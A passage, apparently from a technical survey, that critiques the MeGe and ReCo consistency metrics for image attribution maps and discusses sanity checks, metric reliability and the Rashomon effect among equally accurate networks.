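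The choice of denominator also affects whether models of different accuracy can be compared. Suppose 80% of agreeing pairs fall below some threshold and 80% of contradictory pairs fall above it. The maps are then equally informative in every row of the next table, and only the share of agreeing pairs changes.

| Share of pairs that agree | Printed "TPR" | Printed "TNR" | Printed score | Standard score |
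|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

When contradictions are rare, the pairs above the threshold are mostly agreeing ones, even if only a small fraction of all agreeing pairs are above it, so the printed score falls. Fel and colleagues say that basing the measure on these rates lets them assess explanations "independently of the accuracy of the predictor". That claim is much closer to true for the standard rates than for the printed ones.

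### One extreme distance

The printed formula is also very sensitive to the largest distance. In the worked example, the score of 0.889 depends on the largest of the ten distances, 0.70, belonging to a contradictory pair. When the threshold is just below 0.70, that pair is the only one above it, so the printed "TNR" is 1. If that distance were 0.55 instead, the printed score would fall to 0.400, while the standard score would still be 0.625.

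This can give uninformative maps a high score. Suppose there are 800 agreeing pairs and 200 contradictory pairs, and the distances have nothing to do with whether the models agree. The largest distance has a 20% chance of belonging to a contradictory pair, and when it does, the printed score is at least 800/999 + 1 − 1 = 0.80. The standard score for such maps would average about 0.05. More images would not help, because a single pair would still determine the result.

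The score is also at least 0.20 if the smallest distance belongs to an agreeing pair, because setting the threshold there gives a printed "TPR" of 1 and a printed "TNR" of 200/999. Because of these two effects, maps that contain no information about the models' disagreements score at least 0.20 in about 84% of cases.

### Whether the published scores used this formula

The published scores are hard to reconcile with such a floor. On CIFAR-10, by the earlier estimate, about 23% of the distances are in S≠, so any method whose smallest distance belonged to an agreeing pair would score at least 0.23 under the printed formula. But four of the seven methods score between 0.09 and 0.15. On ImageNet, where the networks' accuracy was about 88%, the same assumptions give a floor of about 0.13, but SmoothGrad scores 0.02.

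The printed formula could give these scores if the smallest distance happened to come from a contradictory pair in each case. The floor would also be lower if the networks did much worse on their training images and mostly made the same mistakes. But the standard formula allows low scores without any such coincidence.

The lower end of the scale supports the same conclusion. Fel and colleagues describe a score of 0 as complete inconsistency. Suppose two contradictory pairs have distances of 0.1 and 0.2, and two agreeing pairs have distances of 0.6 and 0.7, so the order is entirely wrong. The standard formula gives 0, while the printed one gives −0.67 if we exclude the threshold of 0.7, where its second fraction is 0/0.

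The most likely explanation is that Fel and colleagues computed the standard rates but wrote down the wrong denominators. The released software could confirm this, but its public descriptions do not. ecosyste.ms' *Xplique*, a copy of the library's introductory page, lists ReCo as a consistency metric but gives no formula. DEEL's metrics documentation does not mention ReCo. Until someone checks the code that produced the published tables, it is safest to treat the scores as rough comparisons between methods on the same networks.

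### Alternatives to a single threshold

The order of the S= and S≠ distributions matters more than the gap between them, so Fel and colleagues considered but rejected two measures of that gap. One was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. The other was the Wasserstein distance, applied here to the two distributions instead of two maps.

For example, if all agreeing pairs are 0.2 apart and all contradictory pairs are 0.6 apart, the Wasserstein distance between the sets is 0.4. It is also 0.4 if the two values are swapped, which is the worst possible result for consistency. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite in both cases, because the distributions do not overlap.

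They also describe a variant that uses the average of "TPR" + "TNR" − 1 over all thresholds instead of the maximum, and report that it gives similar results. In the worked example, this average is 0.34 with the printed rates, leaving out the undefined value at the largest distance, and 0.31 with the standard ones. The choice of denominator matters much less here because an extreme distance affects only one of many terms. The variant needs a different scale, however, because perfect separation gives an average of 0.5 with the standard rates, not 1.

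### Hard images

Even with the standard rates, a high ReCo does not necessarily mean that the maps reflect the models' disagreements. ReCo uses one threshold for all images, and the distances between maps may be larger for some images whether or not the models agree.

Suppose 60 pairs come from easy photographs, on which the models always agree and the maps are 0.2 apart. Another 40 pairs come from cluttered photographs, on which the models agree half the time and the maps are always 0.6 apart. With a threshold of 0.2, 60 of the 80 agreeing pairs are at or below the threshold and all 20 contradictory pairs are above it, so the standard score is 0.75. But for any one photograph, the distance is the same whether or not the models agree. The score is 0.75 only because cluttered photographs are harder to classify and also have less similar maps.

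On Fashion-MNIST, large distances between explanations and contradictory predictions may occur together because of the shape of the clothes. Gradient × Input has a ReCo of 0.37 there, and Saliency has 0.10. As with MeGe, the black background makes Gradient × Input maps agree, and more so when it fills more of the picture. Shirts, coats and pullovers leave little of the picture black and are easy to confuse with one another, while trousers leave more of it black and are easy to recognise. On CIFAR-10, which has no such background, Gradient × Input scores lower than Saliency.

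The remedy would be to compare agreeing and contradictory pairs on the same image. Cross-training provides few such comparisons. Most contradictions arise because the model that never saw the image misclassifies it, and then every pair the procedure uses for that image is either contradictory or discarded. An experimenter could instead withhold some images from all five models. A withheld image would provide both kinds of pair if at least two models classified it correctly and at least one did not. The two kinds would also no longer differ in whether the models had trained on the image, because none of them would have.

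### The published scores and the choice of method

Fel and colleagues report the following scores for normally trained ResNet-18 networks, with μ-Fidelity for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Fidelity, CIFAR-10 | ReCo, CIFAR-10 | ReCo, EuroSAT | ReCo, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Saliency | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
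| Gradient × Input | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Grad-CAM has the highest ReCo on two of the datasets and the second highest on EuroSAT. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 networks, RISE scores 0.59, Saliency 0.20, Gradient × Input 0.17 and SmoothGrad 0.02.

On CIFAR-10, fidelity and ReCo rank the methods in almost the same order. Their rank correlation is 0.955, compared with 0.57 between fidelity and MeGe. The only differences are that Grad-CAM++ and RISE swap places and that SmoothGrad and Saliency tie on ReCo. ReCo therefore adds very little to a fidelity score when choosing a method on this dataset, and fidelity requires only one trained model instead of five.

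Seven methods are too few to establish a general relationship, and much of the correlation comes from the difference between the three methods with coarse maps and the other four. The coarse methods, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE, have the top three scores in both columns. If the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average about 0.75.

There are at least two possible reasons for the division. One is that a faithful map depends on what the model responds to, so it is more likely to change when another model responds differently. In that case, fidelity contributes to consistency. The other is that fine-grained noise may lower both scores, because it weakens the correlation between the map and the drops in the logit and makes all pairs of maps dissimilar, including those of agreeing models. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these two possibilities.

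On ImageNet, ReCo does distinguish two methods that fidelity barely separates. Saliency and SmoothGrad have almost equal fidelity, at 0.47 and 0.48, but their ReCo scores are 0.20 and 0.02. Saliency is the better of the two by ReCo, and also by MeGe.

Fel and colleagues recommend using the three scores in order, to choose a method that is as faithful as possible and then, if possible, consistent and representative. On ImageNet, they single out RISE and Grad-CAM for their good fidelity, and prefer RISE because of its MeGe and ReCo scores. Putting fidelity first is sensible, since even an edge drawing has a perfect MeGe.

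The rule does not always lead to a decision. On CIFAR-10, the three coarse methods have the highest fidelity scores, between 0.84 and 0.91. Among them, Grad-CAM has the highest ReCo score, with 0.64 against 0.49 for Grad-CAM++, but Grad-CAM++ has the highest MeGe score. Fel and colleagues do not specify how to weigh ReCo against MeGe or how large a difference in fidelity should be decisive. Their tables for EuroSAT and Fashion-MNIST contain MeGe and ReCo scores but no fidelity scores, so a reader cannot apply the rule's first step.

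The amount of computation each method needs may settle some of these choices. Fel says that one RISE explanation takes about 8,000 runs of the network, while Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and a quick backward pass through the last layers. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM also beats RISE on all three scores, so there is no reason to do the extra computation.

The choice also depends on the network. SmoothGrad, which does poorly in the table, has the highest ReCo of the seven methods on 1-Lipschitz networks.

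### Consistency within one model

The condition that equal explanations imply equal predictions also makes sense for a single model. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, fix the model and vary the input. If two inputs have the same explanation, the model should give them the same label. They also call this consistency, but treat it as one part of faithfulness rather than a separate property.

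Their example is a classifier that identifies the type of landscape in a photograph. If it labels one photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra", every other photograph with that explanation should also get the label "savannah". The consistency of an explanation is the probability that a random input with the same explanation has the same predicted label. The consistency of the whole system is the average of this probability over all inputs.

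Suppose ten photographs share the explanation "contains a zebra", and the classifier labels nine of them "savannah" and one "desert". The consistency is 0.9 for each of the nine and 0.1 for the tenth, so the average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Dasgupta and colleagues show that this average measures how well someone could guess the prediction from the explanation alone. Someone who guesses at random in proportion to the predictions, "savannah" 90% of the time and "desert" 10% of the time, will be right with probability 0.82, while someone who always guesses "savannah" will be right with probability 0.9. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the error of guessing in proportion, here 0.18, is at least the error of the best fixed guess, here 0.1, and at most twice that.

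This version of the condition is easier to justify than the one for two models, which can use the same evidence differently, as they did for the husky and the wolf. A single model uses evidence the same way for every input, so an explanation can leave out how the model uses it and still determine the label.

Some attribution methods still fail the test. The model with the logit 3a + b − 2 has the gradient (3, 1, 0) for every input. Its logit is 2 for the input (1, 1, 1) and −2 for (0, 0, 1), so the same Saliency map accompanies opposite predictions. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a gradient determines a function only up to an added constant, and that the explanation is incomplete without that constant. LIME can fail because it may describe a document only by which words are present. Two documents with the same words in a different order then get the same explanation, although the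 model may label them differently.

SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, is perfectly consistent in this sense. Its scores for an input add up to the model's output minus a constant that is the same for every input, so two inputs with the same explanation must have the same output.

But the guarantee does not hold across models, because each model has its own constant. Models A and C in the section on fidelity, with logits of 3a + b − 2 and 3a + b − 5, make contradictory predictions on the input (1, 1, 1). With zero as the baseline, both have SHAP scores of (3, 1, 0). Adding the constants, −2 for A and −5 for C, gives the correct logits of 2 and −1. SHAP is therefore consistent within each model but produces the same map for two contradictory predictions. Showing the constant next to the map would reveal the difference, but ReCo would still not detect it, because it uses only the ranking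 of the scores.

The within-model test needs no retraining and no correct labels, but it is hard to apply to attribution maps because two photographs almost never have exactly the same map. If every map is unique, each is trivially consistent with itself, and the definition gives a perfect score of 1. *DISCRET* (2024), a paper on explaining estimates of treatment effects, uses an estimator from Dasgupta and colleagues that avoids this by comparing each input only with other inputs that have the same explanation. An input with no matches contributes 0, so a set of unique maps would score 0 instead of 1. Dasgupta and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can verify the consistency of a black-box system from samples unless many inputs share an explanation.

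Dasgupta and colleagues also define a second property, sufficiency, which is closer to the older idea of how many instances an explanation covers. If "contains a zebra" justifies the label "savannah" for one photograph, then every photograph with a zebra should get that label, even one with a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". One can check this for a rule because it is clear which photographs contain a zebra. For an attribution map, it is often unclear which other photographs it applies to, so they assess such methods only for consistency.

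Both properties depend on the inputs the model will receive. An explanation that ignores marsupials may be adequate for an animal classifier in North America but not in Australia, so they recommend measuring both properties again for each new setting. To measure them for attribution maps, one would first have to group similar maps, for example by recording only which regions contain the highest scores. Coarse groups would combine photographs that the model treats differently, and fine groups would leave most maps unique, so the result would depend on the size of the groups.

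## Sanity checks: do the measures capture what they are meant to?

Nobody knows how representative or consistent a network's explanations really are, so there is no correct value to compare a MeGe or ReCo score with. Attribution maps have the same problem. One response is the sanity check, a test that any valid method or measure must pass. Passing does not prove that the method or measure works. Adebayo and colleagues devised the best-known sanity checks for attribution maps, and Fel and colleagues adapted them to test MeGe and ReCo.

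### Randomising a network

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps for the same images before and after. They either worked down from the output layer until the whole network was random, or randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

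The second test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it reproduces more than 95% of them. Shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, so the network has to memorise them, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. If an attribution method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot explain how the images relate to their labels.

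The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever the calculation passes back through a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. For Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the outcome depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores.

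Adebayo and colleagues use a tiny network to show how a map can look meaningful without any learning. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. The pattern of active ReLUs, and therefore the gradient, is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge. The edges of the object therefore stand out in the map even if the filter is random.

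### Objections to the randomisation tests

A map may stay the same after randomisation because of the images rather than the attribution method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) illustrates this with MNIST. Each image contains only a digit on a blank background, so a random network may well respond to the digit, as a trained one should. The two maps can then be alike even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the network. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the experimenter tests it on.

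Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on other parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On complete digits, the Guided Backpropagation maps for this network differed clearly from those for a random network. In another, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object relevant to each network's task. Both methods pass the revised test, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the check is too weak to distinguish between most methods.

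Sanity-check results also depend on the type of data. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Integrated Gradients responded to randomised weights on text whether or not it multiplied by the input, but on images it responded only without that multiplication.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* raises a different objection, that randomising the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers, trained or random, can respond to it either, so a faithful map must give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in another group of the same size, random weights make the weaker group's total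 larger than the stronger group's at most about 6% of the time.

Many networks, including the ResNets used by Fel and colleagues, also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. In the paper's experiments, randomising a single layer of a ResNet-34 left the 1,000 logits for an image clearly correlated with their original values.

A faithful map should therefore change only partly, while a map full of noise changes completely and gets a better score. This may explain a conflict in the paper's ImageNet results. Guided Backpropagation did worse than three gradient methods on the randomisation test but much better on a fidelity test that replaced patches of the image with blurred copies. The paper recommends using randomisation only to check whether a map depends on the network at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

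Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it with another map, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other version does not compare maps at all. It measures how disordered a map is by the entropy ξ of a histogram of its scores, and computes

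(ξ after randomising all weights − ξ before) / ξ before.

The idea is that a network with random weights has nothing to explain, so its maps should be more disordered. This version of the test measures the relative rise in the maps' entropy after the weights are randomised, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a result of 0.25. It ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. Every tested method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no version.

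The repaired test is still a poor way to rank attribution methods. In some settings, it ranked purely random maps slightly above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Researchers nevertheless use it as a metric, for example in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of remote-sensing images.

### Degrading the networks behind MeGe and ReCo

Fel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the measures. If a network has learned badly, its explanations should be less general and less consistent, so MeGe and ReCo should fall as the learning gets worse. They tested this on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, EuroSAT and Fashion-MNIST, with five networks from cross-training in each of seven conditions:

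- normal training
- Gaussian noise added to 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers
- training with 5%, 10% or 30% of the labels wrong

They report a total of 175 networks. Four datasets, seven conditions and five folds account for 140, and the paper does not explain the other 35. They also describe the noise inconsistently. The main text gives the percentages as shares of the layers, while the appendix says that every convolutional layer received noise and that the number of weights affected varied. A ResNet-18 has about 20 convolutional layers, so 5% could mean one entire layer or some of the weights in every layer.

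The noise was strong in either case. The appendix gives its distribution as N(0, 0.5). In a layer with 3 × 3 filters and 32 input channels, weights typically start with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the noise's standard deviation is at least six times as large.

Fel and colleagues found that, for every attribution method they tested, both scores fell as the damage increased, whereas μ-Fidelity had stayed flat under the same kinds of damage. They plot the falls as curves but do not state their size. The scores for Grad-CAM and RISE were among those that fell most. Every real method scored higher than the random maps included as a control. Fel and colleagues conclude that the measures pass, but they call the test "necessary but not sufficient".

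### What a fall in the scores shows

The noisy-weights condition is the less informative half of the experiment, because independent noise makes the maps differ regardless of what strategies the networks learned. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so noise in the weights is also noise in the map. The table shows the effect on five linear models that start with identical weights and each receive their own noise. The weights and the noise are both normally distributed, and the noise level is relative to the spread of the original weights.

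| Noise level | Spearman correlation between two maps | Distance | MeGe by the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The test has some justification, since the noise changes what the models respond to and faithful maps should therefore differ. But MeGe is meant to measure whether an explanation depends on its image having been in the training set, and noise added after training affects seen and unseen images alike. Nearly any measure of the distance between retrained networks would pass this test, as would plain accuracy, which doesn't involve explanations.

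Adding the same noise to all five models would be a useful control. It would damage the linear models as badly as separate noise does, but their maps would remain identical and MeGe would stay at 1. A fall in MeGe under separate noise therefore shows that the models have diverged, but not that their strategies have become less general.

Wrong labels make a better test because they act through training and encourage memorisation. But sorting the distances into S= and S≠ removes the memorised images from MeGe. Suppose a panda photograph is labelled "raccoon". The four networks trained on it memorise "raccoon", while the fifth, which was not trained on it, predicts "panda". Whether "panda" or "raccoon" counts as correct, only one of the two predictions is right, so all four distances between the fifth network's explanation and the others' go into S≠. The fall in MeGe must therefore come almost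 entirely from other photographs.

Damage also changes the sorting by lowering accuracy. Suppose accuracy falls from 78% to 50% on new images and from 99% to 60% on training images, with independent errors. The share of sorted distances in S= then drops from 77% to 38%. As in the worked example for MeGe, losing the harder photographs could raise the score. Severe damage could instead lower it. Two ten-class networks that guess at random are both right on 1% of images, and nothing the networks share would make their maps agree on those images.

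The printed formula for ReCo gives lower scores when contradictions are rare. Damage makes contradictions more common, so the formula pushes the score up, against the reported result. In the earlier example, where 80% of each kind of pair is on the correct side of the threshold, the same drop from 77% to 38% would raise the printed score from 0.47 to 0.58. This bias cannot have caused the fall that Fel and colleagues report, but it may have made it smaller.

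A lower ReCo also may not mean less consistency. Suppose the maps of two intact networks are 0.2 apart when the networks agree and 0.6 apart when they contradict each other, so that ReCo is 1. After heavy damage, both distances are about 0.8 and ReCo is close to zero. But the maps of contradictory networks now differ more than before, so they better satisfy the original condition for consistency. ReCo has fallen because the agreeing networks no longer have similar maps.

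Restricting MeGe to images that all the networks classify correctly would again help. Plotting both scores against accuracy would also help, by showing whether they vary between equally accurate networks. Anyone repeating the experiment would first have to choose between the printed and standard versions of ReCo.

### Tests with known answers

A stronger test would use data for which the experimenter knows how general a strategy is. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks are a template for this, because their design determines which object a network must use to succeed. To test MeGe, one could stamp small marks at random positions on otherwise uninformative pictures, so that a network can identify the class only by the mark. Every picture of a class would have the same mark in one version, while in others the class would have many different marks, each on only a few pictures.

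Such a test would probably reveal a limit of cross-training. Suppose a mark appears on just two pictures. With five folds, both pictures are in the same fold about 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the network trained without the first picture is trained on the second. If one example is enough to learn the mark, this network will classify the first picture correctly and highlight the same spot as the other networks. With three pictures per mark, the chance that all of them are in one fold is only 4%. MeGe may therefore barely distinguish a strategy that covers three pictures from one that covers thousands, although the older surveys define representativeness by the number of pictures covered.

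The pictures with a digit and a shape could be used to test ReCo. One would train some networks to classify by the digit and others by the shape, then show them pictures in which the two indicate different classes. Explanations should highlight different objects for networks that disagree and the same object for networks that agree. If an attribution method correctly finds the object each network uses, ReCo should be close to 1.

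Memorised examples would provide another test. An experimenter could add a few hundred randomly labelled pictures to the training data and check whether their maps depend more on training than the maps of ordinary pictures do. The comparison would have to use all the distances before sorting, because most of these pictures would be sorted into S≠.

The opposite kind of test makes a change that should have no effect. Rearranging the channels of a hidden layer, together with the weights that connect to them, does not change the network's output for any input. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes neither the predicted class nor the ranking of the pixels. MeGe and ReCo should stay the same in both cases if the distance uses only ranks. A distance that depends on scale would fail the second test, and that dependence would also help to explain the published MeGe scores below 0.5.

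Attribution methods that ignore the network are also useful controls. The random maps of Fel and colleagues ignore both the network and the image, which makes them easy to beat on MeGe. An edge detector ignores only the network, so its MeGe would stay perfect however badly the network was damaged. ReCo handles this case better, because no threshold can separate agreeing from contradictory pairs when every distance is zero, and the standard formula gives a score of 0.

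### Reliability

Psychologists have long had to evaluate tests of properties they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. They distinguish validity, whether a test measures what it should, from reliability, whether its results are consistent. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out that a test must be reliable to be valid, and that one can check reliability without knowing the correct answers.

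Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied these ideas to fidelity metrics. They treated each image as an examiner that ranks the attribution methods, with the metric as the marking scheme. If the metric is reliable, different images should produce similar rankings. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

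A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The experiment used one network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, all 10,000 test images, four attribution methods and an edge detector as a baseline. One metric removed up to 100 pixels in order of their scores and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. The other, called faithfulness, removed one pixel at a time and correlated the drops with the scores, much like μ-Fidelity with sets of one pixel. The table shows alpha when removed pixels were replaced with the dataset's average colour.

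| Metric | With the edge detector | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the 100 highest-scoring pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Removing the 100 lowest-scoring pixels | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Even in the best result, rankings from different images disagreed about half as much as random rankings would. The metrics were also inconsistent with each other. For a given attribution method, the correlation across images between faithfulness and the drop from removing high-scoring pixels ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. In tests that removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, the edge detector was among the best methods, though it uses no information about the network. Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from one network don't establish how reliable these metrics are in general, and they recommend repeating the checks for each new network and dataset.

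One could apply the same test to MeGe by computing a separate score for each image. ReCo needs many pairs to find a threshold, so it would need a score for each group of images instead. Tomsett and colleagues did not check test-retest reliability, because their network and methods were fixed and would give the same scores every time. For MeGe and ReCo this is perhaps the most important check, since both depend on the particular five networks that training produced. Without repeating the cross-training with new folds and seeds, nobody can tell whether SmoothGrad's MeGe of 0.46 on CIFAR-10 is really higher than Saliency's 0.45.

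### Harmless and disruptive changes

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, combine two requirements in a framework called MetaQuantus. A metric should barely react to changes that leave the network's predictions the same and react strongly to changes that alter them. They make harmless changes by multiplying each weight by a random factor very close to 1 or adding tiny amounts of noise to the image, and disruptive changes by using much stronger noise. They then check whether the distribution of the metric's scores stays the same after harmless changes and shifts after disruptive ones, and whether the rankings behave as expected. The final score averages four such results and lies between 0 and 1.

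They tested ten metrics from five categories, not including MeGe and ReCo. On ImageNet, the averages ranged from 0.480 to 0.698. The lowest was for Bhatt and colleagues' metric, the μ-Fidelity that Fel and colleagues used. After harmless changes, an attribution method kept its place in this metric's ranking for an image only about a third of the time, which is no better than ranking the three methods at random. Averaging over 10,000 images, as Fel and colleagues did, removes much of this noise, but a μ-Fidelity score for a single image may mean little.

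The original randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues scored 0.697, almost the highest. Hedström and colleagues (2024) compared it with their two repaired versions in 16 combinations of data, network and attribution methods. The original never scored highest, but the differences were often small, and all scores were between 0.52 and 0.74.

These scores are easier to compare with each other than with the ideal value of 1. One of the four components is the average p-value of a statistical test for whether a harmless change shifted the scores. If such a change causes only random fluctuations, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Even a metric that is perfect on the other three components might therefore score no more than about 0.875 overall.

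The degradation experiment of Fel and colleagues covers only the disruptive half of this framework. Their two tests with moving points and noisy images check the distance between maps, not the finished measures. Adding the harmless half would take little compute, because one could multiply the weights of the existing networks by factors close to 1 and recompute both scores without retraining. But passing both halves would not establish validity, because accuracy also stays the same under harmless changes and falls under disruptive ones.

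### Evidence of validity

Work on other kinds of explanation provides fuller procedures. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses measurement theory to evaluate metrics for concept-based explanations. To test reliability, it computes each measure twice for the same concepts, compares the results on different parts of the data, and checks whether human raters agree. Cross-training could adopt the comparison across parts of the data without extra computation, by computing MeGe separately on several random groups of images.

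*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which concerns the interpretation of a model's neurons, requires nine checks before anyone uses its instrument on a new model. Two compare the results with what chance would produce, and if either fails, the researcher should not interpret any of the results. The other seven show the instrument's limits, such as how much the results depend on the number or length of the prompts, but do not block its use. For MeGe, random maps and maps of unrelated images could provide the comparison with chance, and varying the seed, the number of folds and the choice of distance could show the measure's limits.

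Measurement theory also provides an indirect test of validity. A measure should correlate more strongly with other measures of the same property than with measures of different properties. MeGe and ReCo seem to measure different properties. Across the seven attribution methods, the rank correlation between their published scores is 0.45 on CIFAR-10, 0.32 on EuroSAT and 0.60 on Fashion-MNIST. ReCo is less clearly distinct from μ-Fidelity, since the two rank the methods almost identically on CIFAR-10.

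There is less evidence that MeGe agrees with other measures of generality. The closest comparison is with Tan's score for how predictable the maps are, and the two measures give different estimates of how much SmoothGrad helps. The studies used different networks and data, which may explain the difference. Computing both scores for the same networks would settle this, and including networks with planted marks would show which score follows the known answer.

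## Why equally accurate models explain differently, and what reduces the difference

Two networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy can have different attribution maps for the same image. This is an instance of the Rashomon effect, which Leo Breiman named in 2001 after an Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is at most ε below that of the best model. If the best network reaches 87% and the tolerance is one percentage point, every network with an accuracy of at least 86% belongs to the set.

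*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject. It notes that most formal definitions of the Rashomon set fix the training data or the family of models, although developers choose both, and proposes a broader definition that fixes neither. Under this definition, the five networks from cross-training belong to one Rashomon set if the tolerance covers their differences in accuracy. MeGe therefore measures how much explanations vary within such a set.

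### Noise, real differences and redundant evidence

Attribution maps of the same image can differ between models because the attribution method is noisy, in which case two runs on a single model also differ. They can also differ because the models respond to different things, for example when only one of them has memorised a watermark. Finally, the data may contain redundant evidence, so models can learn to rely on different parts of it without losing accuracy. This is also a real difference between the models, but it doesn't make either one worse.

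When features are redundant, models with identical outputs can have different explanations. Suppose a panda's two ears are always visible together, so that the features x₁ and x₂ are equal in every photograph. All models with the logit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and w₁ + w₂ = 4 then give the same output for any given photograph. For the input (1, 1), the Gradient × Input map can be (4, 0), (2, 2) or (0, 4), and each is perfectly faithful to its own model. Only an altered photograph can distinguish these models. If someone paints over the second ear, their logits become 4, 2 and 0.

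Rerunning the attribution method on one model separates the method's own noise from differences between models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, did this with a dataset that records 30 measurements of each breast tumour, giving 435 pairs of features. They used KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random samples, and called a pair unstable if the order of its two features flipped more than 10% of the time. When they ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, 11% of the pairs were unstable. Using four times as many background samples reduced this to 4%. When they instead trained 20 networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable.

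Most of the instability in this case therefore came from retraining. But Caraker and colleagues ranked features by their average importance over many patients, and averaging removes some of the noise. Noise may account for more of the instability in the map of a single photograph, especially with RISE or SmoothGrad.

### Varying one source of randomness at a time

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, examined which part of the training process makes explanations differ. They trained pools of 100 networks. Within a pool, they varied only the initial weights, only the order of the training data, only the dropout pattern (which units the training procedure randomly switches off at each step), or all three. They did this for each combination of five datasets and four batch sizes, for a total of 80 pools and 8,000 networks.

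Three of the datasets are tables of numbers: ISOLET (617 acoustic features of spoken letters), Optical Digits (64 coarse pixel values) and Waveform (21 features). The models are small fully connected networks for these three datasets and ResNet-20s for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The next table shows the accuracies for a batch size of 32, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Mean accuracy, all three vary | Spread, all three | Spread, initial weights | Spread, data order | Spread, dropout |
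|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOLET | 86.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Optical Digits | 95.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Waveform | 84.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The spread is the standard deviation across the 100 networks. Apicella and colleagues formed Rashomon sets with ten tolerances between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. They compared the maps of two networks in a set whenever both predicted the same class for an input, whether or not the prediction was correct. They measured similarity by top-k overlap, with k set to 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of the features.

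On the tabular datasets, explanations generally overlapped least between networks with different initial weights, and more between networks that differed only in data order or dropout. The overlap was also low when all three varied, so the initial weights seem to have the largest effect. The image datasets showed the same tendency, but the differences between the sources were much smaller. The pattern was similar for all four attribution methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, an occlusion method, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. Apicella and colleagues plot the overlaps but don't tabulate them, so their ordering of the sources is more useful than any single value.

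This ordering may arise because the random initial weights make a network rely more on some redundant features than others, and a different data order rarely changes which ones.

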